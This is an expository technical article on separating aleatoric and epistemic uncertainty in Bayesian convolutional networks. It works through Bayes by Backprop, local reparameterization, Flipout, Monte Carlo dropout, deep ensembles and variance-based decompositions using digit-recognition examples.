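# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in Bayesian convolutional networks, and the effect of more training data

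## Two kinds of uncertainty and what a Bayesian network adds

A Bayesian convolutional network is an image-recognition network whose weights, the adjustable numbers that training tunes, have probability distributions instead of single values. It can therefore give many predictions for the same image, each from a different plausible set of weights, where an ordinary network gives only one. Researchers use the variation in these predictions to estimate how uncertain the network is and why. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when an image is noisy or a label is unreliable. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little training data to settle what the weights should be.

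### From pixels to probabilities

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A convolutional network passes this grid through a series of layers. The first layer has a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, perhaps five by five. The network slides each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch of image resembles the filter's pattern, such as a vertical stroke, so each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The network then applies a nonlinear function to the map, usually one that replaces negative values with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. Filters in that layer respond to combinations of strokes, and filters in deeper layers respond to larger shapes.

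The last layer produces one score per class, which means ten scores for handwritten digits. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)}$$

If the score is 4 for "1", 3 for "7" and 0 for the other eight digits, softmax gives 66% to "1", 24% to "7" and about 1% to each of the rest. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to raise the probability that the network assigns to the correct label of each training image.

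Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warn against reading a softmax output such as the 66% as a measure of how far to trust the answer. A trained network has one value for each weight, so it computes one function of the image, and that function returns a number for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training set. In their two-class example, all the training points lie in a narrow band. The fitted curve keeps rising beyond the band, and softmax converts its height into a probability of 1 for a point far from any data. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, give part of the reason. Networks that use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, extend their scores in nearly straight lines outside the data, so the scores typically grow with distance and the softmax output drifts towards certainty in one class.

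Softmax also has to divide the full 100% of probability among the classes the network knows. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs, which can only answer "cat" or "dog" when shown a picture of a cactus. Confident mistakes occur on real photographs too. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reproduces two test images that EfficientNet, an image classifier from that year, got wrong. It labeled one "typewriter keyboard" with 83% probability and the other "stone wall" with 88%.

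The softmax output is still useful. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) reports that softmax probabilities differed enough between familiar and unfamiliar images for detection to work, even though the probabilities on misclassified images made softmax a poor direct measure of confidence. So a single set of weights gives some signal of uncertainty, but not the reason for it, and the reason determines what to do next.

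### A smeared digit and a crossed seven

A network that reads handwritten digits might well split its prediction about evenly between two digits for each of two images. One is a smear that might be a 1 or a 7. The other is a crisp 7 with a bar across its stem, as many Europeans write it, when the training set held only sevens without the bar. Ten thousand more smears of the same kind would only confirm that the writers meant about half of them as ones. A few hundred labeled crossed sevens would probably teach the network to recognize the second image.

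The uncertainty about the smear is *aleatoric*, from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice. It comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more examples of the same kind do not remove it. Label noise, meaning wrong training labels, is also aleatoric. The uncertainty about the crossed seven is *epistemic*, from the Greek for knowledge. It comes from not knowing the right model, and more data should reduce it. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026), the most-cited definition in deep learning comes from *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017), which describes epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty "which can be explained away given enough data".

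The crossed seven is also an example of *out-of-distribution data*, inputs of a kind that the training set did not contain. A photograph of a shoe would be a more extreme example. Epistemic uncertainty can be high for such inputs, but it can also be high for ordinary ones, as when a network has trained on only fifty digits.

One benchmark for much the same contrast starts with MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) adds an equal number of artificial digits, which a generative network produces by blending pairs of real ones, and gives each blend several sampled labels. The blends are a source of aleatoric uncertainty that no amount of training should remove. To test epistemic uncertainty, *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) pairs the mixture with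 Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images that the network never sees in training and on which its epistemic uncertainty should be high.

### Why the line moves

How much of the uncertainty counts as noise depends on the modeller and the model. The standard reference on this point is a structural engineering paper, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009). They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (their term for aleatoric) if not. In a line that Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote, they say the two concepts make unambiguous sense only "within the confines of a model of analysis". In the usual example, someone who knew a die's starting position and every rotation it made could predict the roll.

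For digits, a sharper camera does some of this work. Suppose that the smear is a smear because a cheap camera blurred away the short top stroke that tells a 7 from a 1. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, give a formula for such missing information. Let $Y$ be 1 if the digit is a seven and 0 if it is a one, let $x$ be the blurred image, and let $Z$ be the detail that the blur destroyed. Then, averaging over $Z$,

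$$\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x,Z)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,Z]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x])^2\big]$$

The left side is the noise with the cheap camera. On the right, the first term is the noise that remains with the sharp camera, and the last term is the part that the extra detail explains. If half of the smears are sevens, the left side is 0.25. If the sharp image moves the probability of a seven to either 0.9 or 0.1, the remaining noise is 0.09, and the other 0.16 is now structure that a network could learn.

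Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that richer inputs generally lower aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit and needs more data. Richer inputs also lower aleatoric uncertainty only on average, and can raise it in a particular case. Heiss and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-square-foot flat on sale for ten million dollars. On those facts a sale looks almost impossible, so the prediction is confident, but learning that the flat is a Park Avenue penthouse moves the probability of a sale closer to a half.

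The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the choice of model. A classifier that can draw only straight boundaries will make errors on a curved problem however much data it gets, and within that model the errors look like noise. *Position* (2025) describes a disagreement over how to classify these errors. One school calls them aleatoric because more data will not remove them within the model class, while the other points out that a better model class would. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that neural networks largely avoid the problem because they are flexible enough for the best available network to come close to the best possible predictor. Gruber and colleagues reply that this assumes images with every relevant feature present and no measurement error. Their objection seems weaker once the camera is fixed, because whatever the camera misses then counts as noise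 by definition.

When the kind of image and the architecture are both fixed, the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are reasonably stable, and epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the weights. Machine-learning researchers also usually use the term this way, according to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists.

### A distribution over weights

Here $w$ stands for all the network's weights and $D$ for the training set of $N$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. The Bayesian treatment needs four distributions.

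The *prior* describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. A common choice, and the one Kendall and Gal use as their example, is a bell curve centred on zero for every weight:

$$p(w)=\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

The *likelihood* is the probability that a given set of weights assigns to the labels in the training set. Each factor is a softmax output of the kind described above:

$$p(D\mid w)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(y_i\mid x_i,w)$$

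Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*, the distribution over weights after the training data have had their effect:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

Weights that fit the labels well, and were not too implausible to begin with, receive most of the probability. A sharply peaked posterior means that the data have nearly settled the matter, while a broad one means that many different networks remain in play. The *predictive distribution* for a new image $x$ is the average of what all those networks predict, with the posterior as the weighting:

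$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

In practice, practitioners usually approximate both the posterior over the weights and the predictive distribution. The denominator $p(D)$ in the posterior is an integral over every possible setting of the weights, which can't be computed exactly for any but the simplest networks, so they fit a simpler distribution in place of the posterior. They then draw perhaps ten or a hundred sets of weights from it, run the image through the network once per draw, and average the softmax vectors.

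Unlike the single network, the draws can disagree with one another. On a plain seven they should agree, because any set of weights that is plausible given the training data gets plain sevens right. Nothing constrains how those weights treat a bar across the stem, so on the crossed seven the draws can scatter, some giving "7" and others "1" or "4". On the smear they should agree again, each giving about half and half. Heiss and colleagues compare cases like the smear to several doctors who all say they are too unsure to make a diagnosis, and cases like the crossed seven to several doctors who give contradictory diagnoses.

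Averaging the predictions loses this difference. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin. If the coin is known to be fair, the predictive probability of heads is one half. If its bias is completely unknown, so that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the predictive probability is also one half. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the spread of the predictions before averaging them.

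### Entropy and variance

Two numbers are in common use for summarising how undecided a vector of class probabilities is. The *entropy* of a vector $p$ is

$$H(p)=-\sum_{c=1}^{K}p_c\log p_c$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all classes are equal. With natural logarithms that maximum is 2.30 for ten digits. The *variance* treats the label as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the place of the true class. The entry for class $c$ then has variance

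$$\mathrm{Var}_c=p_c(1-p_c)$$

which is zero when $p_c$ is 0 or 1 and largest, at 0.25, when $p_c$ is one half. An even split between "1" and "7" has an entropy of 0.69 and a variance of 0.25 for each of the two classes. A 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.33 and a variance of 0.09.

Both numbers depend only on the probability vector they are computed from. Suppose that half of the draws for the crossed seven give "7" with certainty and half give "1". The averaged vector is then an even split with an entropy of 0.69, the same as for the smear. Critics of softmax have made the same complaint about ordinary networks, that the entropy of a single output cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) examines this argument. With several draws, we can also measure how much the probability of "7" varies between them. Its variance is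 0.25 for the crossed seven and zero for the smear. Entropy-based and variance-based formulas both use this kind of disagreement between draws to split the total uncertainty into its aleatoric and epistemic parts.

### What the name predicts

An estimate of epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) state in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that with infinite data the posterior concentrates and epistemic uncertainty vanishes. So if someone trains the same architecture on 1,000 digits, then 10,000, then 60,000, the epistemic estimate for ordinary test digits should drop on average at each step, while the aleatoric estimate should settle at a level set by the noise in the images. This theory applies to the exact posterior, and experiments are needed to check whether estimates from an approximate posterior behave the same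 way.

Young constructs a case in which more of the same data never reduces epistemic uncertainty. Inputs are 0 or 1, and every training example has input 0, where the label is a fair coin flip. At input 1 the label equals a hidden bit, set in advance by a single fair coin flip. The training examples carry no information about this bit, so the standard epistemic measure for a prediction at input 1 stays at $\log 2$, or 0.69, however many examples there are. Observing a single label at input 1 brings it to zero. The case is artificial, but adding plain sevens to the training set to reduce uncertainty about a crossed seven has much the same problem. So if epistemic uncertainty stayed high on pictures of clothing while the digit set grew, that would not be evidence against a method, but it would be if the uncertainty stayed high on test digits from the same source as the training set.

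## Training a distribution over convolution filters

### Why the posterior needs an approximation

The posterior is hard to compute exactly because of its denominator, $p(D)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$. Calculating $p(D\mid w)\,p(w)$ for one setting of the weights takes a single pass through the training set, but the integral covers every setting.

LeNet-5, a small digit-reading network from 1998 that appears in many experiments on Bayesian convolutional networks, has about 61,000 weights. Trying only two values for each weight would take $2^{61{,}000}$ passes, a number with more than 18,000 digits. Some simpler models have a formula for the integral, but Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues point out in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) that the functional form of a neural network does not lend itself to such a formula.

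One way to avoid computing the integral is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the space of weights that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Gillis and Trappenberg consider it more faithful to the true posterior than the alternative described next, but computationally demanding and sensitive to its settings.

The cheaper alternative is *variational inference*. It starts from a family of simple distributions $q_\theta(w)$ and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ until $q_\theta$ is as close as possible to the exact posterior. The fitted distribution is the *variational posterior*. The usual family gives every weight its own bell curve:

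$$q_\theta(w)=\prod_j \mathcal{N}(w_j;\,\mu_j,\sigma_j^2)$$

This choice is *mean-field*, meaning that it treats every weight as independent of the others. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\big[\log q_\theta(w)-\log p(w\mid D)\big]$$

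This looks circular, since it contains the posterior that nobody can compute. But Bayes' rule says that $\log p(w\mid D)=\log p(D\mid w)+\log p(w)-\log p(D)$. Substituting this and rearranging gives

$$\log p(D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)}_{\mathcal{L}(\theta)}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big)$$

The left side does not depend on $\theta$, so any change to $\theta$ that raises $\mathcal{L}$ lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. A computer can estimate every term in $\mathcal{L}$. Since a KL divergence is never negative, $\mathcal{L}$ cannot exceed $\log p(D)$, so it is usually called the *evidence lower bound*.

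The expected log-likelihood in $\mathcal{L}$ measures how well networks drawn from $q_\theta$ fit the training labels. On its own it would typically drive every $\sigma_j$ towards zero, leaving an ordinary network with one value per weight. The KL divergence from the prior is a charge for moving away from the prior. For one weight with a standard normal prior it is

$$\mathrm{KL}=-\log\sigma+\frac{\sigma^2+\mu^2}{2}-\frac12$$

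For a weight with a mean of 0.5, the KL penalty is 0.13 if the standard deviation is 1, 1.93 if it is 0.1, and 4.23 if it is 0.01. Below 0.1, each tenfold reduction in standard deviation adds about 2.3 to the penalty, so training narrows a weight's distribution only where this improves the fit by more than the penalty increases.

### One step of Bayes by Backprop

Ordinary gradient training works out how the loss changes when each weight changes a little, and moves the weight accordingly. Here the adjustable numbers are $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and the weights are random draws from them. Blundell and colleagues, in the method they named Bayes by Backprop, move the randomness outside. They draw a number $\epsilon$ from a fixed standard normal distribution and set

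$$w=\mu+\sigma\epsilon,\qquad \sigma=\log(1+e^{\rho})$$

so that $w$ is an ordinary function of $\mu$ and $\rho$, which gradients can pass through. Training adjusts $\rho$, which can be any number, and the formula for $\sigma$ always returns a positive value.

Take one weight with $\mu=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.1$, which means $\rho=-2.25$, and a standard normal prior. The step begins with a draw of $\epsilon$ for every weight. If this one is 1.2, the sampled weight is 0.62. The training images then go through the network with all the sampled weights in place, and ordinary backpropagation returns the gradient $g$ of the loss $-\log p(D\mid w)$ with respect to each. Suppose that $g=-2$ here, so a larger weight would fit the labels better. For this prior, the gradients of the full objective simplify to

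$$\Delta_\mu=g+w,\qquad \Delta_\rho=\Big[\epsilon\,(g+w)-\frac1\sigma\Big]\frac{1}{1+e^{-\rho}}$$

which come to −1.38 and −1.11. With a learning rate of 0.001, subtracting them moves the mean from 0.5 to 0.5014 and the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.1001. The next step draws a new $\epsilon$ and starts again. Blundell and colleagues stress that $g$ is the gradient that backpropagation computes anyway, and both updates only scale and shift it.

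The $-1/\sigma$ in the second formula widens the distribution at every step. The other part narrows it when the weight matters. If the loss rises steeply on both sides of the mean, a high draw produces a positive gradient and a low draw a negative one, so $\epsilon g$ is positive on average. Averaging over $\epsilon$ and setting the gradient to zero gives the width at which the two balance:

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{1+c}$$

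Here $c$ is the average curvature of the loss in the direction of that weight. A weight that has no effect on the loss has $c=0$ and keeps the prior's standard deviation of 1. A weight with $c=99$ has a standard deviation of 0.1.

In practice, each training step uses a minibatch of a few hundred images, so it needs only a share of the KL term. A simple scheme divides the term evenly over the $M$ minibatches in a pass through the data. Blundell and colleagues preferred to give minibatch $i$ the share $2^{M-i}/(2^M-1)$, so that the first gets about half, the second about a quarter and so on. With 256 images per minibatch, MNIST has 235 minibatches. The first ten carry 99.9% of the KL term, so the network trains almost entirely on the labels for the rest of the pass.

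For the prior, Blundell and colleagues chose a mixture of two Gaussians centered on zero, a narrow one that keeps most weights near zero and a wide one that allows a few large weights. The introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the two Gaussians default standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.5. Blundell and colleagues also tried learning the prior's widths during training, but got worse results. They suggest that the prior, with so few parameters, quickly adapts to the poor weights of early training and then keeps the network near them.

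### Two convolutions in place of one

*A Comprehensive guide to Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Variational Inference* (Shridhar, Laumann and Liwicki, 2018) applies Bayes by Backprop to convolutional networks. It changes where the random numbers enter the computation, using a method from *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (Kingma, Salimans and Welling, 2015).

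Kingma and colleagues set out to solve a problem with the usual practice of drawing the weights once per minibatch. Every image receives the same noise, so averaging the gradient over more images does not cancel it. Drawing separate weights for each image would cancel it but take too much computation. A fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so each image would need a million random numbers.

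However, weights affect the rest of the network only through their layer's outputs, and each output is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights. If the weights are drawn independently from bell curves, the sum also follows a bell curve, with a mean and variance that are easy to compute. The program can therefore draw the outputs directly, which takes 1,000 random numbers per image for the same layer.

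Shridhar and colleagues give each filter weight the variance $\alpha\mu^2$, where $\alpha$ is a number that training adjusts. Consider a filter with four weights at one position in an image. The inputs under it are (1, 2, 0, 1), the means of its weights are (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, 0.4), and $\alpha$ is 0.1 for all of them. The mean of the output is what an ordinary filter would compute:

$$1(0.5)+2(-0.3)+0(0.2)+1(0.4)=0.3$$

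The variance uses the squares of the inputs and of the means:

$$0.1\,\big[1(0.25)+4(0.09)+0(0.04)+1(0.16)\big]=0.077$$

The standard deviation is therefore 0.28. If the random draw $\epsilon$ is 1, the output is 0.58, and if it is −1, the output is 0.02. The third weight contributes nothing to either sum, because its input is zero.

A whole layer does the same calculation at every position. Both sums have the form of a filter sliding over a grid of numbers, so each is a convolution:

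$$b=A*\mu+\epsilon\odot\sqrt{A^2*(\alpha\odot\mu^2)}$$

Here $A$ is the layer's input, $*$ is convolution and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The convolution for the mean slides $\mu$ over the input, as in an ordinary network. The convolution for the variance slides $\alpha\mu^2$ over the squared input. It reuses $\mu$, so its only new parameter is $\alpha$. The fully connected layers at the end of the network work the same way.

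The variance must stay above zero. Shridhar, Laumann and Liwicki (2018), in *Uncertainty Estimations by Softplus normalization in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain that a variance of zero would turn the weight back into a single number and the method back into ordinary training. They use the *softplus* function, which also appeared above in the formula for $\sigma$:

$$\mathrm{softplus}(x)=\log(1+e^{x})$$

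Softplus returns 0.0067 for −5, 0.69 for 0 and 5.0067 for 5, so it is close to ReLU for large positive and negative inputs but never reaches zero. It also replaces ReLU throughout the network. Softplus cannot prevent zero variance when a weight's mean is exactly zero, because the variance $\alpha\mu^2$ is then zero for any $\alpha$.

Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018) note in *Flipout* that drawing outputs is exact only for fully connected layers without weight sharing. A convolutional layer uses the same filter at every position, so if a draw makes one filter weight too large, it is too large everywhere in the image. Separate noise at each position gives each output the right mean and variance, but no one set of weights could have produced all the outputs together. Suppose the patch in the example repeats at 100 positions and a later layer averages the outputs. The variance of the average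 is still 0.077 with a real draw of the filter, but 0.00077 with separate noise at each position. Real images are less uniform, and training can respond by raising $\alpha$, so the effect on a trained network is hard to predict, but its predictions probably vary too little.

Each weight has two parameters, so LeNet-5 goes from about 61,000 parameters to 123,000. Shridhar and colleagues say training takes longer than for an ordinary network by a factor of twice the number of draws per step. They use 10 to 25 draws, so training would take 20 to 50 times as long. They also report no difference in prediction time, which can be true only of a single pass with the means, since averaging 25 draws takes 25 passes. They halved the number of filters in AlexNet, a larger image network, intending to match the original's parameter count. But halving the filters in two successive layers quarters the weights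 between them. By the layer sizes they list, the convolutional weights fall from 2.17 million to 0.55 million, so even with two parameters per weight, the smaller network has about half as many convolutional parameters as the original.

### Flipout and Monte Carlo dropout

Flipout puts noise on the weights but varies it between images. It draws one set of perturbations, the $\sigma\epsilon$ part of each weight, for the whole minibatch. For each image, it then draws a random sign for every input and output of the layer, and multiplies each weight's perturbation by the signs of its input and output. A bell curve centered on zero is symmetric, so a flipped perturbation is as likely as the original and every image still gets a valid draw. The layer with a million weights needs only 2,000 signs per image. In all the networks that Wen and colleagues tested, the variance of the gradient fell in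 inverse proportion to the minibatch size, as it would with independent draws. A training step takes about twice as much computation as one with shared noise. Flipout also avoids the difficulty with weight sharing, because the noise is on the filter itself.

*Monte Carlo dropout* needs no new parameters at all. Dropout is an older technique against overfitting that switches off a random selection of units at each training step. Programs normally turn it off for prediction. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run the same image through the network many times with different units missing, and treat the outputs as predictions from different weight draws. In symbols, a layer's weight matrix is

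$$W=M\,\mathrm{diag}(z),\qquad z_j\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p)$$

where $M$ holds the trained weights and each $z_j$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. A zero removes everything that unit $j$ sends to the next layer.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, extended this to filters by applying dropout after every convolution. Most practitioners used dropout only in the fully connected layers, because adding it after convolutions made test error worse. Gal and Ghahramani traced this to the usual way of making predictions, which scales the weights by $p$ and runs the network once. Averaging 50 random passes worked much better. In their version, a filter can be on at one position of an image and off at the next, so no single filter produces the whole map. Sampling outputs has the same weakness.

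Shridhar and colleagues object that Monte Carlo dropout is not really Bayesian. Bayes' theorem includes a prior, they argue, and the dropout approach places none on the network's weights. As a description of the derivation this is wrong. The 2015 paper they criticize starts from a standard normal prior on each weight matrix, takes the dropout distribution as $q$, and arrives at the same variational objective that Bayes by Backprop uses. The KL term becomes a penalty on the squares of the weights, which is *weight decay*, something most practitioners add to the loss anyway. In the more general version of the derivation, the strength $\lambda$ of the weight decay fixes the prior. For a classifier trained on $N$ images, with a prior of standard deviation $1/l$,

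$$\lambda=\frac{p\,l^2}{2N}$$

With $p=0.5$, 60,000 images and a common weight decay of 0.0005, $l^2$ is 120 and the prior's standard deviation is 0.09. The prior exists, but someone who sets the weight decay out of habit has chosen a fairly narrow one without considering it, so Shridhar and colleagues are partly right.

A more serious objection concerns the posterior that dropout assumes. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) points out that this posterior gives probability to only a finite set of weight settings. With two weights there are four: both on, both off, or either one alone. The probability of each depends on a dropout rate that is chosen in advance and not adjusted to the data. *Variational Bayesian Dropout* adds that the objective is ill-defined, because a distribution concentrated on isolated points is singular relative to the true posterior, so the KL divergence between them has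 no finite value. Gal and Ghahramani approximate this term to get a usable penalty, so dropout has a variational derivation, though a loose one.

The two-convolution layer that Shridhar and colleagues propose as the alternative is also closer to dropout than they suggest. Kingma and colleagues showed that a version of dropout with Gaussian noise is equivalent to giving each weight the variance $\alpha\mu^2$, where $\alpha$ equals the dropout rate divided by one minus the rate. An $\alpha$ of 0.1 corresponds to dropping about 9% of the units. Weights in the two-convolution layer have the same form, with an $\alpha$ that training can adjust for each weight. Kingma and colleagues needed a log-uniform prior, which does not have a finite total probability, and *Variational Bayesian Dropout* attributes pathological behavior in the posterior to that prior. Shridhar and colleagues instead use a Gaussian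 prior, which avoids that difficulty.

### Deep ensembles

A *deep ensemble* is several ordinary networks, often five, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced the method under that name. The ensemble averages its members' softmax outputs to make a prediction, and researchers treat disagreement between members as epistemic uncertainty. The method has no variational objective and no distribution to sample from, so the members are samples of the weights only in a loose sense. Five networks take five times as much compute to train and five times as much storage as one.

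Neural networks have many separate regions of good weights. Ensembles have an advantage because members with different starting points tend to end up in different regions, whereas a mean-field posterior usually spreads out around a single one. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard and report that methods covering several regions consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates.

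### What independent weights leave out

A mean-field posterior cannot represent dependence between weights. If two weights in a filter read neighboring pixels that are equally bright in every training image, the data can determine the sum of the weights but not their individual values. Suppose each weight has a standard normal prior and the data determine the sum to within about 0.1. In the exact posterior, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.71, because an increase in one can be offset by a decrease in the other. A mean-field posterior varies the weights independently, so it has to give each a standard deviation of about 0.1 to keep the sum close to the value that fits the data. This matches the formula $\sigma^2=1/(1+c)$ above, with a curvature $c$ of 100.

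For an image where the pixels are equal, at 1 and 1, the exact posterior and mean-field give similar standard deviations for the filter's output, 0.10 and 0.14. For an image where they differ, at 1 and −1 after centering, the exact posterior gives 1.41 and mean-field still gives 0.14. Mean-field therefore underestimates the standard deviation by a factor of ten on an input unlike the training data, where epistemic uncertainty matters most. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* also attributes mean-field methods' tendency to underestimate uncertainty to the missing covariance between weights.

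Foong and Burt (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved a related limit for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In some simple cases, neither mean-field posteriors nor Monte Carlo dropout can be much more uncertain between two groups of training points than at the groups themselves. Exact inference did not have this problem in their experiments, so the approximation causes it. They also proved that deeper networks can in principle give flexible uncertainty estimates under the same approximations, but similar failures could still appear when they trained deeper networks.

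Recent variational networks try to restore the relationships at a lower cost. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, write each weight matrix as the product of two thin ones:

$$W=AB^{\top}$$

If $W = AB^\top$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, $A$ and $B$ might each have 1,000 rows and only 20 columns. Each entry of $A$ and $B$ has an independent Gaussian distribution, trained with Bayes by Backprop. The entries of $W$ depend on one another because each entry of $A$ affects a whole row of $W$ and each entry of $B$ affects a whole column. This layer has 80,000 parameters, compared with 2 million for the mean-field version and 1 million for an ordinary layer. However, $W$ has rank at most 20, and the resulting error depends on how much of the best full matrix cannot be represented within that limit.

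In their tests on fully connected, recurrent and transformer networks, the method predicted about as well as a five-member ensemble while using up to 33 times fewer parameters, and it detected out-of-distribution inputs better than mean-field did. Ensembles sometimes still achieved higher likelihood on ordinary test data. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) applies the same construction to a convolutional network, a version of EfficientNet that grades retinal photographs, with 30 weight draws per image.

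Another approach puts a distribution only on the final layer's weights. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a 2024 method of this kind, variational Bayesian last layers, in which the filters and all the other earlier weights have single values. In LeNet-5, the distribution would cover 840 of about 61,000 weights. The predictive distribution then has a formula, so the network needs only one pass instead of repeated draws. But such a network cannot represent uncertainty about its filters. If no filter responds to the bar on a crossed seven, the final layer receives the same numbers as for a plain seven, so the two predictions are the same whatever the distribution over its weights.

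## Splitting the spread of predictions into two parts

For one image, a Bayesian convolutional network draws $T$ sets of weights, $w_1,\dots,w_T$, and returns a vector of class probabilities $p_t$ for each. The usual ways of splitting the uncertainty need only these vectors, so they apply equally to Bayes by Backprop, Monte Carlo dropout and the members of a deep ensemble. Gillis and Trappenberg organize their survey around the idea that any method that yields a set of predictions can be combined with any measure that takes such a set as input.

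Suppose there are only two classes, "7" and "1", and two draws for each image. For the smear, both draws give (0.5, 0.5). For the crossed seven, one draw gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other gives (0.1, 0.9). The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) for both images. The results would be the same with 100 draws for the crossed seven if half gave each vector.

### The law of total variance

Let $Y_c$ be 1 if the image belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise. Producing a label from the predictive distribution takes two random steps. The network first draws weights, and then a label comes from the probabilities that those weights assign to the image. The law of total variance divides the variance of the result between the steps:

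$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_c)=\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y_c\mid w)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[Y_c\mid w]\big)$$

This is the identity that described the blurred and the sharp camera, with the weights in place of the missing detail. Once the weights are fixed, $Y_c$ is the toss of a biased coin with mean $p_c$ and variance $p_c(1-p_c)$. Writing $\bar p_c$ for the average of $p_c$ over the weights turns the identity into

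$$\bar p_c(1-\bar p_c)=\mathbb{E}_w\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_w(p_c)$$

To check it, expand the right side into $\mathbb{E}[p_c]-\mathbb{E}[p_c^2]+\mathbb{E}[p_c^2]-\bar p_c^2$. The squares cancel and leave $\bar p_c-\bar p_c^2$.

The term $\mathbb{E}_w[p_c(1-p_c)]$ is the noise that would remain, on average, if the right weights were known, so it estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The term $\mathrm{Var}_w(p_c)$ measures how much the prediction varies with the weights, so it estimates epistemic uncertainty. For the crossed seven, each draw has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1, so the aleatoric variance is 0.09. Each draw lies 0.4 from the mean of 0.5, so the epistemic variance is 0.4² = 0.16, and the two sum to 0.25. For the smear, the aleatoric variance is 0.25 and the epistemic variance is zero.

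Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, use the same law for networks that predict a quantity such as a position or a cost. They suggest taking square roots because variances have awkward squared units. For the crossed seven, this gives parts of 0.3 and 0.4 and a total of 0.5, so the parts no longer add up to the total.

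The two parts add up to the total only if the total is computed from the averaged prediction. A single pass with the mean weights generally gives a different vector, because the network is not a linear function of its weights. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, estimate both parts from one pass, so they must assume that the two vectors are equal. They describe this assumption as a condition of the split itself and admit that it is false in practice. The assumption is needed for their one-pass estimate, but not for the identity above.

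### The estimator for classification

The formula that most work on Bayesian convolutional networks uses comes from Won, Paik and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty quantification using Bayesian neural networks in classification*, a paper usually cited as Kwon et al., which applies it to medical images of strokes and retinal blood vessels. It handles all the classes at once by replacing variances with covariance matrices:

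$$\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\mathrm{diag}(p_t)-p_tp_t^{\top}\Big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-\bar p)(p_t-\bar p)^{\top}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

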